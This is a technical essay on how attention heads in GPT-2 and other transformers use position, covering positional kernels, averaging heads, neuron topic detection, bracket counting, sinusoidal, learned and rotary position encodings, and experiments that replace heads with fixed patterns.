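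The essay measures a kernel's breadth by its effective token count, which is the reciprocal of the sum of its squared weights. For example, if the weights shrink by a factor of $e$ every 25 tokens, the effective token count is 50, and the last 50 tokens hold 86% of the weight.

Gibson groups the layer's twelve heads, numbered 0 to 11, by kernel and by the tokens they favour. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues provide a partly independent check in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). They isolated the part of the attention score that depends only on the two tokens. For each current token, they ranked all 50,257 vocabulary entries by this part and measured how well the ranking picked out the tokens that often come just before it in web text. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

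| Group | Heads | Kernel | Score for common token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining word pieces | 3, 4, 7 | Local | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| Contextual | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Slowly decaying | 0.73, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| Finding duplicates | 1, 5 | Slowly decaying (1), near uniform (5) | 0.40, 0.29 |
| Unexplained | 11 | Near uniform | 0.81 |

Head 7 fits its group well. When the current token is "iens", it gives the highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which combine with "iens" to form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The duplicate finders score below chance, as expected of heads that match a token with itself.

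Other heads fit this pattern less well. Head 6 has a broad kernel but matches common pairs better than heads 3 and 4. Head 11, which Gibson could not explain, is second at this. It may collect associated words from anywhere in the text, though that is only a guess. The kernel shows where a head can attend, so a full description also needs the content factor.

### Why the denominator hardly changes

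Each weight is the product of a kernel weight $\pi_j$ and a content factor $c_j$, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. Changing one token changes this sum and therefore every weight, which makes it hard to say what any single token contributes. For a head with a broad kernel, though, the sum hardly changes from one stretch of text to the next.

To see why, fix the current token and treat the others as independent draws from one distribution, so that their content factors have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The kernel weights sum to one, so the denominator has mean $\mu$. The variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by the square of its kernel weight:

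$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j c_j\Big) = v \sum_j \pi_j^2 = \frac{v}{N}$$

where $N$ is the effective token count. The typical deviation is therefore $\sqrt{v/N}$. If the content factors vary by as much as their mean, the denominator varies by about 45% with an effective count of 5, 14% with 50 and 4.5% with 500.

A small $v$ also helps. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but head 6 gives more weight to keywords than to common function words, while head 9 weights tokens more evenly. Gibson found that the denominator varied more for head 6 than for head 9.

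Tokens in real text are not independent. A recipe repeats cooking words, and an argument may use many technical terms close together. If such tokens have similar content factors, they shift the denominator in the same direction, and the formula understates its variance. Measurements are better evidence than the formula. In *Positional kernels of attention heads*, Gibson placed the token " the" at positions 500 to 600 of several texts and plotted each head's denominator. Within a text, the denominator stayed fairly stable for the heads with slowly decaying kernels, apart from head 1. The denominators of heads 6 and 8 fluctuated with the density of keywords, but less than those of the three local heads. The essay calls a head contextual if it has a broad kernel and depends only weakly on content and on the current token.

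### Six heads as a bag of tokens

If the denominator of head $h$ is close to a constant $D_h$, the head's output becomes a sum in which each token's contribution no longer depends on the others. The six contextual heads also have nearly the same kernel, so their outputs can share one sum. Write $c_h(t)$ for the content factor that head $h$ gives to a token with embedding $t$, and define

$$u(t) = \sum_h \frac{c_h(t)}{D_h}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, t$$

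Leaving aside what the position vectors contribute to the values, the six heads together add

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, u(t_j)$$

to the current token's vector. Each vocabulary entry has a fixed vector $u(t)$, and the heads output a weighted mean of these vectors, in which recent tokens count for more.

This resembles a bag of words, an old method of text classification that records how often each word occurs but ignores word order. Here order matters only through the kernel. If the kernel shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 25 tokens, swapping two neighbours changes their weights by about 4%. The mean cannot contain a separate count for every token, because six heads with 64 numbers each provide at most 384 independent numbers. Gibson expects this to do little harm, since any one text covers few of the many possible topics.

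### Predicting what neurons detect

The feed-forward layer that follows has 3,072 neurons. Each multiplies the current token's vector by its own input parameters and activates if the result is high enough. Multiplying those parameters by $u(t)$ gives each vocabulary entry a positive or negative contribution to that neuron. The six heads then supply the neuron with a weighted mean of recent tokens' contributions.

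The six heads add an average of the tokens' contributions to a neuron's input, so the most they can add is the largest contribution from any single token. *Positional kernels of attention heads* selects the roughly 100 neurons for which this maximum is above 5.0. For most of these neurons, the tokens with the largest contributions share a topic, a language or a sentiment, such as astronomy, cooking, medieval history or Spanish.

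Neuron 704 separates British from American English. The tokens " UK", " favour", " centre" and "£" raise its input, and " favor", " center" and " Texas" lower it. The neuron adds up evidence word by word, much like naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats words as independent clues. The model can use the result when it has to choose between British and American spellings.

The web texts that activate neuron 704 most are price lists full of "£" signs, so some automated tools have mislabelled it a finance neuron. Because of the averaging, a text comes closest to the maximum activation by repeating the tokens with the largest contributions, which few ordinary British texts do. The list of contributions also shows what the neuron responds to in ordinary prose.

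Gibson compared the prediction with the real model for neuron 1710, which responds to religious text. The predicted input followed the overall rise and fall of the real one but was off by about 0.5 at individual points. The prediction was usually right about whether the neuron was active.

Several assumptions contribute to the errors:

- Gibson fixes the current token as " the". With most other tokens the denominators are also stable, but $u(t)$ then depends on the current token. Gibson considers this the main source of error.
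- The constants $D_h$ come from one calibration text with an average density of keywords. On ordinary prose, this makes heads 6 and 8 wrong by up to about 25% and the other heads by much less. Code may need its own calibration text.
- Layer normalisation makes the split between position and content inexact. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which keeps this problem small for most of a text.
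- Near the start of a text, the marker that opens it takes a large share of the weight and weakens the contribution of the six heads.

Errors of this size matter little for identifying which topic a neuron detects, but they matter if later layers depend on its exact activation.

### Averages over a selected set

A head can also average evenly over only some of the tokens. A duplicate-token head gives high scores to copies of the current token, wherever they are, and low scores to everything else. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 tokens are copies, including the current token itself, and that they score 9 above the rest. With a uniform kernel, each copy gets 24% of the weight, and the reciprocal of the sum of the squared weights is about 4. For the kernel alone it is 1,000, so a head with a broad kernel does not necessarily average over many tokens.

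If the gap is very large, a duplicate-token head cannot count copies from their content, because the mean of four identical values equals any one of them. With a gap of 5, the copies receive 13% of the total weight if the current token is the only one and 37% if there are four, so the strength of the output depends on the number of copies. In GPT-2 the values also contain position vectors, and the mean of these vectors gives some information about where the copies are.

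A head's positional kernel determines which duplicates it attends to. Head 5 finds duplicates almost equally well at any distance, whereas heads 1 and 10 give more weight to those nearby. Head 10 also spreads its weight fairly evenly over tokens that are not duplicates, so Gibson includes it among the contextual heads. Earlier work on how GPT-2 tracks repeated names found that heads 1 and 10 were more active than head 5 in finding duplicates. *Positional kernels of attention heads* suggests that heads 1 and 10 help with grammar, where nearby repeats matter most, while head 5 may detect repeats from much further back.

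Kamoda and colleagues found that head 1 attends mostly to the current token in ordinary web text. The matching score is highest for identical tokens, and the current token always matches itself.

### Averaging in later layers

For later layers, the essay estimates each head's kernel by averaging its keys at every position over about 500 texts. This method is rougher because these layers build up their own information about position, such as which sentence a token belongs to. In GPT-2 small, the second layer has many heads with broad kernels, and several behave as fixed kernels with hardly any content factor. The third and fourth layers have many local heads. The essay suggests that the model first summarises the surrounding text and then builds more precise representations. GPT-2 medium has a similar arrangement, as does GPT-2 XL to some extent.

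If a head is a fixed kernel, a much simpler operation should be able to replace it. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, sorts the heads of GPT-2 and related models into positional and content classes. In the heads that qualify, a fixed convolution replaces the attention calculation, using the same distance-based weights for every text.

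A second layer of averaging does not give an even average of the original tokens. The first token contributes to the mean at every position, whereas the last one contributes only to its own. With two layers of exact averaging over 1,000 tokens, the first token ends up with 0.75% of the total, the 500th with 0.07% and the last with 0.0001%. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the general formula for $H$ layers. For a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text, its influence relative to an even share is

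$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, and with more layers it grows without limit towards the start of the text. The formula leaves out the residual stream, which preserves each token's own vector and so weakens the effect in a real model.

### How averages reveal position

In a model without position encoding, an even average over the tokens so far can reveal position when the first token has no distinctive value. If the values are independent, with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the mean of $m$ of them has variance $s^2/m$, so the head's output tends to get smaller as the text goes on.

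*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an untrained model with GPT-2's dimensions. With the usual random starting parameters, the attention scores have a variance of only about 0.008, so nearly every head starts out as an averaging head. Chi and colleagues fed the model random vectors and trained a small classifier to predict each position from the model's internal vectors. Its average error was well below 128 positions, the average error from always guessing the middle of a 512-token sequence.

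This information survives layer normalisation because the residual stream adds the average to the token's own vector, whose variance does not shrink. Layer normalisation rescales the sum, which does not change the share of the variance that each part contributes. In Chi and colleagues' setting, the token's own vector supplies a fraction $m/(m + 236)$ of the combined variance at position $m$, which is 4% at position 10, half at position 236 and 68% at position 512.

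The signal weakens with distance from the start, since the variance of the mean halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501. Repeated and related words weaken it further because their values are correlated. If the average correlation is $r$, the variance of the mean levels off at $r s^2$ instead of going to zero. In a trained model without position encoding, Chi and colleagues found that the variance in the lowest layer fell with position much as predicted, but higher layers departed from the prediction.

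Later tests suggest that trained models have a better signal available. Two averages that share most of their terms are similar, so a token's vector resembles those of its neighbours more than those further away. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* compares this similarity with the variance in six-layer models trained on four small tasks. Its score is the share of token pairs that a signal puts in the right order, with about 0.5 for chance. Before training, both signals score at least 0.97 in the last layer. After training, they differ:

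| Task | Similarity, last layer | Variance, last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding two numbers | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Reversing a number | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Finding a digit's position | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Recovering a reordering | 0.76 | 0.43 |

On two of the tasks, the variance orders pairs no better than chance, while the similarity still orders most pairs correctly. Neither signal can be the whole explanation, because the models solve tasks that require exact positions.

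These inputs had at most about 22 tokens, which favours the similarity signal. For independent values, Dawes and colleagues estimate that the cosine similarity between even averages over $m$ tokens and over $m-d$ tokens is about $\sqrt{(m-d)/m}$. For averages ten tokens apart, this is 0.71 at position 20 but 0.995 at position 1,000. They also trained models without position encoding that alternated windowed and global layers. When the windows were large, and so closer to an average over all tokens, the models did not develop a consistent preference for recent tokens and predicted much worse.

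Shrinking averages can also affect a model that has position vectors. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* examines a two-layer attention-only model. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In this model it gave slightly more weight to recent tokens, even in random text. The preference remained with the position vectors removed and seven of the eight first-layer heads switched off. The essay tentatively attributes it to the first layer, where most heads average more values at later positions and so produce smaller outputs. The practical effect was small. If a token had occurred twice with different successors, the model clearly favoured the more recent successor only when the second occurrence was within about four tokens.

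In models with rotary encoding, scores should depend only on relative distance, but the causal mask adds some information about absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measures how much absolute position leaks into the attention weights. For the first five positions of one model, the measure was 0.254 with the causal mask and 0.050 with attention in both directions. The leak was largest at the start of the text, where each new token also changes an average the most.

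### Counting brackets with an average

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a complete example of counting by averaging. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most parameters to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The models had so few connections that the researchers could follow a calculation from the input tokens to the prediction. One task was to close a list with a single bracket if it is flat and a double bracket if it is nested.

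The model solves it in three steps. First, the embedding of an opening bracket sets a few numbers in the token's vector that no other token sets in the same way, and a head in layer 2 combines them into one entry of its value. Second, this head averages. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are the same at every position, so all the scores are nearly equal. If $k$ of the $m$ tokens so far are opening brackets and each has a value of $a$, the head outputs about

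$$\frac{a k}{m}$$

The third step turns this amount into a yes-or-no answer. A head in layer 4 uses it as its query, so its scores rise with the apparent depth. This model also has an attention sink, an extra learned term in the softmax denominator that takes up weight without passing anything on. If $m$ tokens have the same score $s$ and the sink has a score of $b$, the tokens together get a share of

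$$\frac{m e^s}{m e^s + e^b}$$

This share is close to 0 when $s$ is far below $b$ and rises steeply towards 1 as $s$ grows. Nearly all the weight goes to the sink in flat lists and to the tokens in nested lists, where the head's output leads the model to predict a double bracket.

The circuit measures the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets, so it should fail in predictable ways. For example, two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same result as one among 20. Gao and colleagues put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, and the model closed the list with a double bracket. They also made a nested list very long, which diluted the average until the model predicted a single bracket. The second failure occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability too, so those models may count in a similar way.

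Their description simplifies the model somewhat, because layer 3 also adds to the number that represents depth. When Gao and colleagues replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of what layer 2 writes, the model's prediction error on general code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution altogether. Layer 3 therefore seems mainly to amplify layer 2's signal.

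GPT-2 small may use a related method. *Positional kernels of attention heads* lists first-layer neuron 1121, to which tokens with an opening parenthesis contribute about +1 and tokens with a closing one about −1. If a head averaged evenly over the tokens, matched pairs would cancel and leave only the unclosed parentheses. The kernel of the contextual heads decays with distance, so the more recent closing parenthesis gets more weight and the pair cancels only in part.

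## Positional heads when position vectors are added to token vectors

The contextual heads in GPT-2's first layer have positional kernels that cover dozens of tokens. Other heads concentrate on a single relative position, usually the previous token, in almost any text. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found such heads in translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. This position was always the token just before or just after the current one. Heads could attend to the next token because the part of the model they studied reads in both directions. The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head. When they fine-tuned a model with a penalty on the number of heads in use, positional heads were among the last to disappear.

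Their criterion depends only on which token has the largest weight. A head can meet it with a fairly flat pattern, and a head that alternates between two neighbouring positions can fail it even if position explains nearly everything the head does. One of the few mainly positional heads that Elhage and colleagues found in their one-layer attention-only models attends to either the current token or the previous one.

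Each position vector identifies an absolute position, so it is not obvious how a head can do this. A previous-token head has to use the same matrix $M$ to match the query at position 57 with the key at position 56, the query at 58 with the key at 57, and so on. If the position vectors were unrelated, $M$ would have to store each of these links separately, which would be hard for a thousand links when queries and keys have only 64 numbers.

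### A shift in position as a rotation

With sinusoidal position vectors, the same operation turns the vector for any position into the vector for the next. For each frequency $\omega$, the vector for position $n$ contains the pair $(\cos \omega n, \sin \omega n)$, which is a point on a circle. Moving one position along the text rotates this point by an angle $\omega$, whatever the starting position. *CAPE* (2021) treats the pairs as complex numbers and writes the rotation as a fixed operator that, applied $m$ times, turns the vector for any position into the vector for the position $m$ later.

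To find the token $d$ positions back, the head can rotate the pair for the current position $i$ backwards by $\omega d$. This gives the pair for position $i-d$, whose dot product with the pair for position $j$ is $\cos(\omega(i-d-j))$. If $M$ does this for several frequencies $\omega_k$ and scales each result by an amplitude $a_k$, the position-position term of the score is

$$p_i^T M p_j = \sum_k a_k \cos\big(\omega_k (i-j-d)\big)$$

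The score depends only on the distance $i-j$. At distance $d$ every cosine equals 1, so no other distance can score higher. Elhage and colleagues give this rotation argument in a footnote to explain their positional head.

Without rotation, $d$ is zero and the head attends to the current token. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes that the plain dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on their distance. It is the same for the next token as for the previous one because cosines are symmetric. In a next-token model, the causal mask removes later tokens anyway.

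Suppose a head has a target distance of 1 and uses the frequencies 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each with an amplitude of 10. The table gives each frequency's contribution to the score.

| Distance | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.5 | Frequency 0.25 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (previous token) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 0 or 2 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 23.9 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 26 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.9 |

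The previous token scores 6.1 higher than its two neighbours, and the fastest wave accounts for 4.6 of that. In a text of 20 tokens, this gives the previous token more than 99% of the weight if the tokens' content has no effect. But the three waves realign about every 25 tokens, the wavelength of the slowest. In a text of 40 tokens, the last query gives 52% of its weight to the previous token and 47% to the token 26 back.

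Adding a slower wave, with a frequency of 0.05 and the same amplitude, fixes this. It widens the gap to distance 26 from 0.1 to 7.0, and the next near-tie is then at distance 127. A sharp positional head therefore needs fast waves to separate the target from its neighbours and slow waves to separate it from distant tokens. The sinusoidal vectors of the original transformer provide both. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, so a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys can combine at most 32 frequencies.

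The target distance does not have to be a whole number. With $d = 0.5$ in the three-wave example, the current and previous tokens tie for the highest score, 11 above the token two back. Even a modest difference in content then breaks the tie, which is one way to build the alternating head that Elhage and colleagues found.

### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 and many other models learn their position vectors, and training tends to arrange these vectors on circles even though nothing in the model requires it. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* examines a small public model that comes with TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. The model's 1,024 learned position vectors form a helix. The dot product of two vectors first falls as the distance between their positions grows, then oscillates, much like a sum of cosines. Because of this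 arrangement, a single transformation can shift nearly all positions by the same number of tokens.

The first and last positions are exceptions. The last one lies near the centre of the helix, perhaps because no later token attends to it, so its location has little effect on the training loss.

GPT-2 small's position vectors have a similar regularity. Thornton measured how far their dot products depart from a pure function of the distance between positions. Over 64 positions, the departure was 94% smaller than for a random matrix.

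*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, an essay on the same two-layer model, tests how much of a head's behaviour comes from these vectors by running the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token vectors only, and with both. Averaging over random tokens removes any effect of particular words, apart from the marker that opens every text.

One first-layer head is a previous-token head. For a query at position 8, counting from 0, the scores computed from position vectors alone are highest at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 have the next highest scores, which are roughly equal, as the symmetry of the cosine formula predicts. After the softmax, position 7 has essentially all the weight. With token vectors alone, all the weight goes to the opening marker. With both, the head splits most of its weight between the marker and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 get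 about 0.07 each.

The peak is therefore lower in the real model than in the position-only run. Layer normalisation probably contributes, because adding a token vector makes the position vector a smaller part of the rescaled sum, which shrinks the gaps between position scores.

The position vectors alone also fail to direct the head from position 1 back to position 0, where the opening marker always appeared in training. The essay then tested the model with an ordinary token at position 0 that was repeated later. The model should have predicted the token that followed it the first time, a task that relies on a previous-token head. It gave that token a probability of about 0.000007, compared with an average of 0.055 when the pair started at position 1. The essay does not establish that this weakness in the head causes the failure, since other parts of the circuit may also treat position 0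 differently.

Another first-layer head attends mainly to the token two back, with a broader peak. From position vectors alone, it gives 0.59 of its weight to that token, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. A parabola through the logarithms of these weights peaks at a distance of about 1.8, so the learned rotation seems to be slightly less than two tokens. Token vectors flatten the peak further, and the head takes roughly a weighted average of the last five tokens.

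### Why nearby tokens have an advantage

Positional heads mostly favour short distances, although the rotation works equally well for long ones. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, attribute this to the smoothness of the position vectors. For each layer and position, they averaged a model's internal vectors over thousands of texts, which leaves mainly the effect of position. In GPT-2 the averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, and the ten lowest frequencies account for more than 99% of the structure in their dot products.

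One explanation for why heads attend locally is that neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and multiplying by $M$ generally keeps them similar. The position-position term therefore changes only gradually from one key to the next. This term is often the largest part of the score, so if it peaks at the current token, the tokens just before it score nearly as high and also receive attention.

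The last step depends on where the peak is, because smoothness spreads attention around any peak, including one at the start of the text. Song and Zhong checked GPT-2's heads and found that in more than 43% of them, the position-position term was highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. This figure excludes heads whose term peaks one token back.

Smooth position vectors also make it hard for a head to attend to just one neighbour. A wave in the attention scores with a wavelength of 100 tokens and an amplitude of 10 gives the target a score only 0.02 higher than the tokens next to it. To attend sharply to the previous token, a first-layer head has to amplify whatever shorter waves the position vectors contain. Smoothness therefore explains broad local heads better than previous-token heads.

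Song and Zhong also found that the directions that encode position are nearly perpendicular to those that encode content, so a positional head can compare positions without also comparing content. When they split the scores of individual heads into parts, attention to neighbouring tokens came almost entirely from the position-position part, while attention to identical tokens came from the content part. The smoothness seems to come from language data, because in a small model trained just to add numbers, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the structure.

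### Position scores in GPT-2's first layer

Kamoda and colleagues derive an attention preference for nearby tokens from GPT-2's parameters alone. The attention score splits into four terms when queries and keys are computed only by matrix multiplication. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. The key's bias changes all of a query's scores equally, so it cancels in the softmax. The query's bias adds two terms, one that depends only on the key's token and another only on its position.

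The term for the key's position rises almost linearly through the text. The causal mask hides later tokens, so the term's highest visible value is always at or near the current token. The effect is like that of ALiBi, except that here the model learned it. For example, if the score rises by 0.5 per token, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.61, and the current token gets 39% of the total.

Unlike a rising line, the position-position term can favour the previous token over the current one, because it goes up and down in waves like the sum of cosines. It also tends to be higher for nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, nearly all the weight fell on the last few tokens, and the distant peaks of the waves almost vanished. In this layer the line therefore partly replaces the very slow waves that a purely sinusoidal scheme would use.

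For queries at position 500 in web text, the prediction from position alone was close to the actual weights for head 7, which joins word pieces. It failed for head 1, where the match between tokens outweighs position. Head 1's token-token scores range from about −50 to 100, while its position-position scores range only from about −40 to 0 (both before the divisor is applied).

Kamoda and colleagues also removed each term in turn and measured how much the weights changed. Removing either of the two terms that mix a token with a position changed the weights less than removing the others, which agrees with the nearly uniform mixed terms that Ke and colleagues saw in BERT. Removing the term for the key's token changed them a good deal. In head 7 this term tends to be higher for rare tokens, so even in a head that strongly favors nearby tokens, the weights depend partly on what those tokens are.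 The analysis applies only to the first layer. Many recent models have no biases, so they cannot produce the rising line in this way.

Learned position vectors give only approximate relative positions. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) ran models on the same sequences with all position numbers increased by 16, 64 or 256. If attention scores depended only on distance, this shift would change nothing. In models that add position vectors, the largest change in a first-layer score was 0.42 to 1.19 times the largest score, and the most likely next token changed at 14% to 87% of positions.

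The changes in the scores overstate the effect on the attention patterns. With a rising line like GPT-2's, moving the whole text adds the same amount to every score, and this cancels in the softmax. The changed predictions are harder to dismiss, though the test used search traces, bracket strings and Python code instead of ordinary prose. Moving a text also moves its first token away from position 0, whose vector is unusual in such models.

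### Replacing positional heads with fixed patterns

Thornton replaces heads with fixed convolutions to test whether they attend by relative position alone. The experiments cover GPT-2 models of three sizes and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. Thornton averages each head's attention pattern over four calibration texts, measures how much the average changes when all positions shift, and classifies heads as positional if it hardly changes. These make up 1.0% to 6.9% of the heads, and in GPT-2 small they are all in the first five layers.

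Thornton then gave each positional head one weight per distance, calculated from its average pattern, while the values still came from the text. As controls, Thornton gave the same number of strongly content-dependent heads either uniform weights or their own average pattern. The table shows each modified model's perplexity divided by the original model's, so 1 means no change.

| Model | Heads replaced | Positional heads, one weight per distance | Content heads, uniform weights | Content heads, own average pattern |
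|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 of 72 | 1.017 | 1.444 | 1.015 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 144 | 1.025 | 1.889 | 0.998 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4 of 384 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 large | 11 of 720 | 0.997 | 1.054 | 1.001 |

For the strongest positional heads, the ratios were between 0.997 and 1.006 in all four models. In GPT-2 small, fixing the weights of six of the seven heads raised perplexity by a total of 0.3%, and one head close to the boundary of the class accounted for the other 2.2%. Removing a positional head from GPT-2 small raised perplexity by 2.75% on average, about the same as removing a content head. The fixed weights therefore preserve nearly all of what these heads contribute, at least on the six texts used for evaluation.

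The ratio of 1.889 is much weaker evidence that the content heads need to compare tokens. Uniform weights remove everything about a head's pattern, including whatever stays the same from text to text. Average patterns also ignore the current text, but replacing the same seven heads' patterns with their averages did not hurt the model's performance. Making these averages uniform would require moving 85% to 91% of the weight. A head that usually puts most of its weight on the first token would have an average this far from uniform.

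The two classes differ in how simple a fixed pattern can be. A positional head needs one number per distance, while a content head's average needs one for every pair of positions. The fairest comparison comes from Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary encoding, where Thornton applied the one-weight-per-distance replacement to both classes. Perplexity barely changed for the ten positional heads (a ratio of 0.998) but rose by 12.8% for the ten most content-dependent heads.

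The test also doesn't show how a head produces its pattern. The strongest positional head in GPT-2 small, head 1 of the first layer, is one of Gibson's two duplicate finders. The other, head 5, is also in Thornton's positional class. Most tokens in a short text have no earlier copy, so a duplicate-finding head mostly attends to the current token, and its average pattern looks positional. Replacing the head's pattern with a fixed one would remove its ability to find real duplicates, but average perplexity on six texts may hardly change.

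Models can rely on fixed patterns much more heavily if they are trained with them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) cites translation experiments from 2020 in which fixed positional patterns replaced all but one head in each encoder layer without reducing translation quality. Fixed patterns could hurt a next-token model more, because it relies on heads that find and copy earlier text.

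In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the patterns of a quarter of the heads halfway through training and let the rest of the model continue to learn. They used next-token models with 124 million parameters, and tested both learned position vectors and rotary encoding. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention. Fixing a quarter of the heads after training raised it by about 8%, so keeping the increase small depends largely on letting the other parameters adapt. Thornton's replacements needed no adaptation, but they affected at most 7% of the heads.

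The fixed patterns had a simple form. Each weight was proportional to

$$e^{\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the key's absolute position and $\rho$ on its distance from the query. Using this form instead of the full average pattern changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. It can describe a previous-token head, with a single high value of $\rho$ at distance 1, but few of the heads that Li and colleagues fixed were of this type. Compared with other heads in the same layers, they spread their weight more evenly and gave only 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, against 41% for the others.

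The selection method somewhat favours averaging heads. It chooses the heads whose weights vary least between texts, and when attention is spread over hundreds of tokens, the weight at any one position is too small to vary much. Still, among heads with similar entropy in the same layer, replacing those with less variation reduced the model's performance less. Many of the heads that do not need queries and keys are therefore averaging heads, and a small drop in performance after replacement is not enough to identify a head as positional.

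## Positional heads with rotary position encoding

Adding position vectors to a model's embeddings mixes position with content, and a positional head then has to separate them. Rotary position encoding introduces position later, by rotating each head's queries and keys. If these are nearly the same for every token before rotation, the head's attention scores depend almost entirely on the distance between tokens.

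### How rotations favour one distance

A head splits each query and key of length $d$ into $d/2$ pairs of numbers. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have 64 pairs per head, and Gemma-7B has 128. Every pair has its own frequency, the angle in radians by which it turns per token:

$$\theta_\ell = b^{-2(\ell-1)/d}$$

With the original base $b$ of 10,000, the first pair completes a full rotation in about 6 tokens and the last in more than 50,000. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 and Qwen2.5 uses 1,000,000, which slows every pair except the first.

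Each pair is a point in a plane, with a length and an angle. Suppose that before rotation, the query's angle in pair $\ell$ exceeds the key's by $\varphi_\ell$. Rotation adds $i\theta_\ell$ to the angle of a query at position $i$ and $j\theta_\ell$ to that of a key at position $j$. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

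$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_\ell |q_\ell|\,|k_\ell| \cos\big(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

This is the same sum of cosines that a head can build from added position vectors. It peaks at distance $r$ if $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell r$ in every pair. In a previous-token head, each query pair is the key pair rotated back by $\theta_\ell$, the angle for one token.

Most of the difference in score between neighbouring positions comes from the fast pairs. With 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and equal amplitudes, moving one token away from the target lowers the sum by only 3%, and the ten fastest pairs account for 94% of that drop. A head can sharpen the peak by making its queries and keys longer in those pairs.

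Rotary encoding does not favour nearby tokens by itself. Its designers argued that attention scores decay with distance, but *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this decay depends on queries and keys that are aligned before rotation, such as vectors of all ones. If the queries and keys are independent and normally distributed, the expected score is zero at every distance. If they start out misaligned, the score can rise with distance.

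Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without position encoding cannot give the previous token nearly all the weight in every text. Their counterexample is a text with repeated tokens, which have identical keys and therefore receive equal weights.

### Slash-dominant heads

In a table of attention weights with one row per query and one column per key, a head that attends a fixed distance back produces a diagonal line. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a head slash-dominant at a distance if its queries give an average weight of at least 0.1 to the token that far back. They measured this in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions, which attract a lot of weight in most texts, and distances from 5 to 499, where links between related words are hard to tell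 from a positional pattern.

All three models have many such heads at distances 0 and 1. At distance 2, Qwen2.5 has 43, but Llama3 has 7 and Gemma has 6. Across the three models, 11 heads qualify at distance 3 and 5 at distance 4. The threshold is lenient, because a head can pass it with 90% of its weight elsewhere. A head can also qualify at several distances. Head 1 in Gemma's first layer gives 30% of its weight to the token two back, 20% to the token three back and 10% to the token four back, so it attends broadly to nearby tokens.

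Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to these heads' queries and keys varying little before rotation. The lengths and the angles $\varphi_\ell$ in the formula are then nearly constant, so the score becomes a fixed function of distance.

They ran the same heads on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary to test whether the pattern depends on the text. They measured how much the queries vary by stacking a prompt's queries as the rows of a matrix and dividing the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. This share is 1 if every query is a multiple of the same vector, which means the matrix has rank one. They did the same for the keys. The table gives some of the results, with layers and heads counted from 0.

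| Model, layer and head | Distance | Weight, real text | Weight, random tokens | Rank-one share, queries | Rank-one share, keys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B, 0.7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma-7B, 13.3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Llama3-8B, 14.26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 13.13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.699 |
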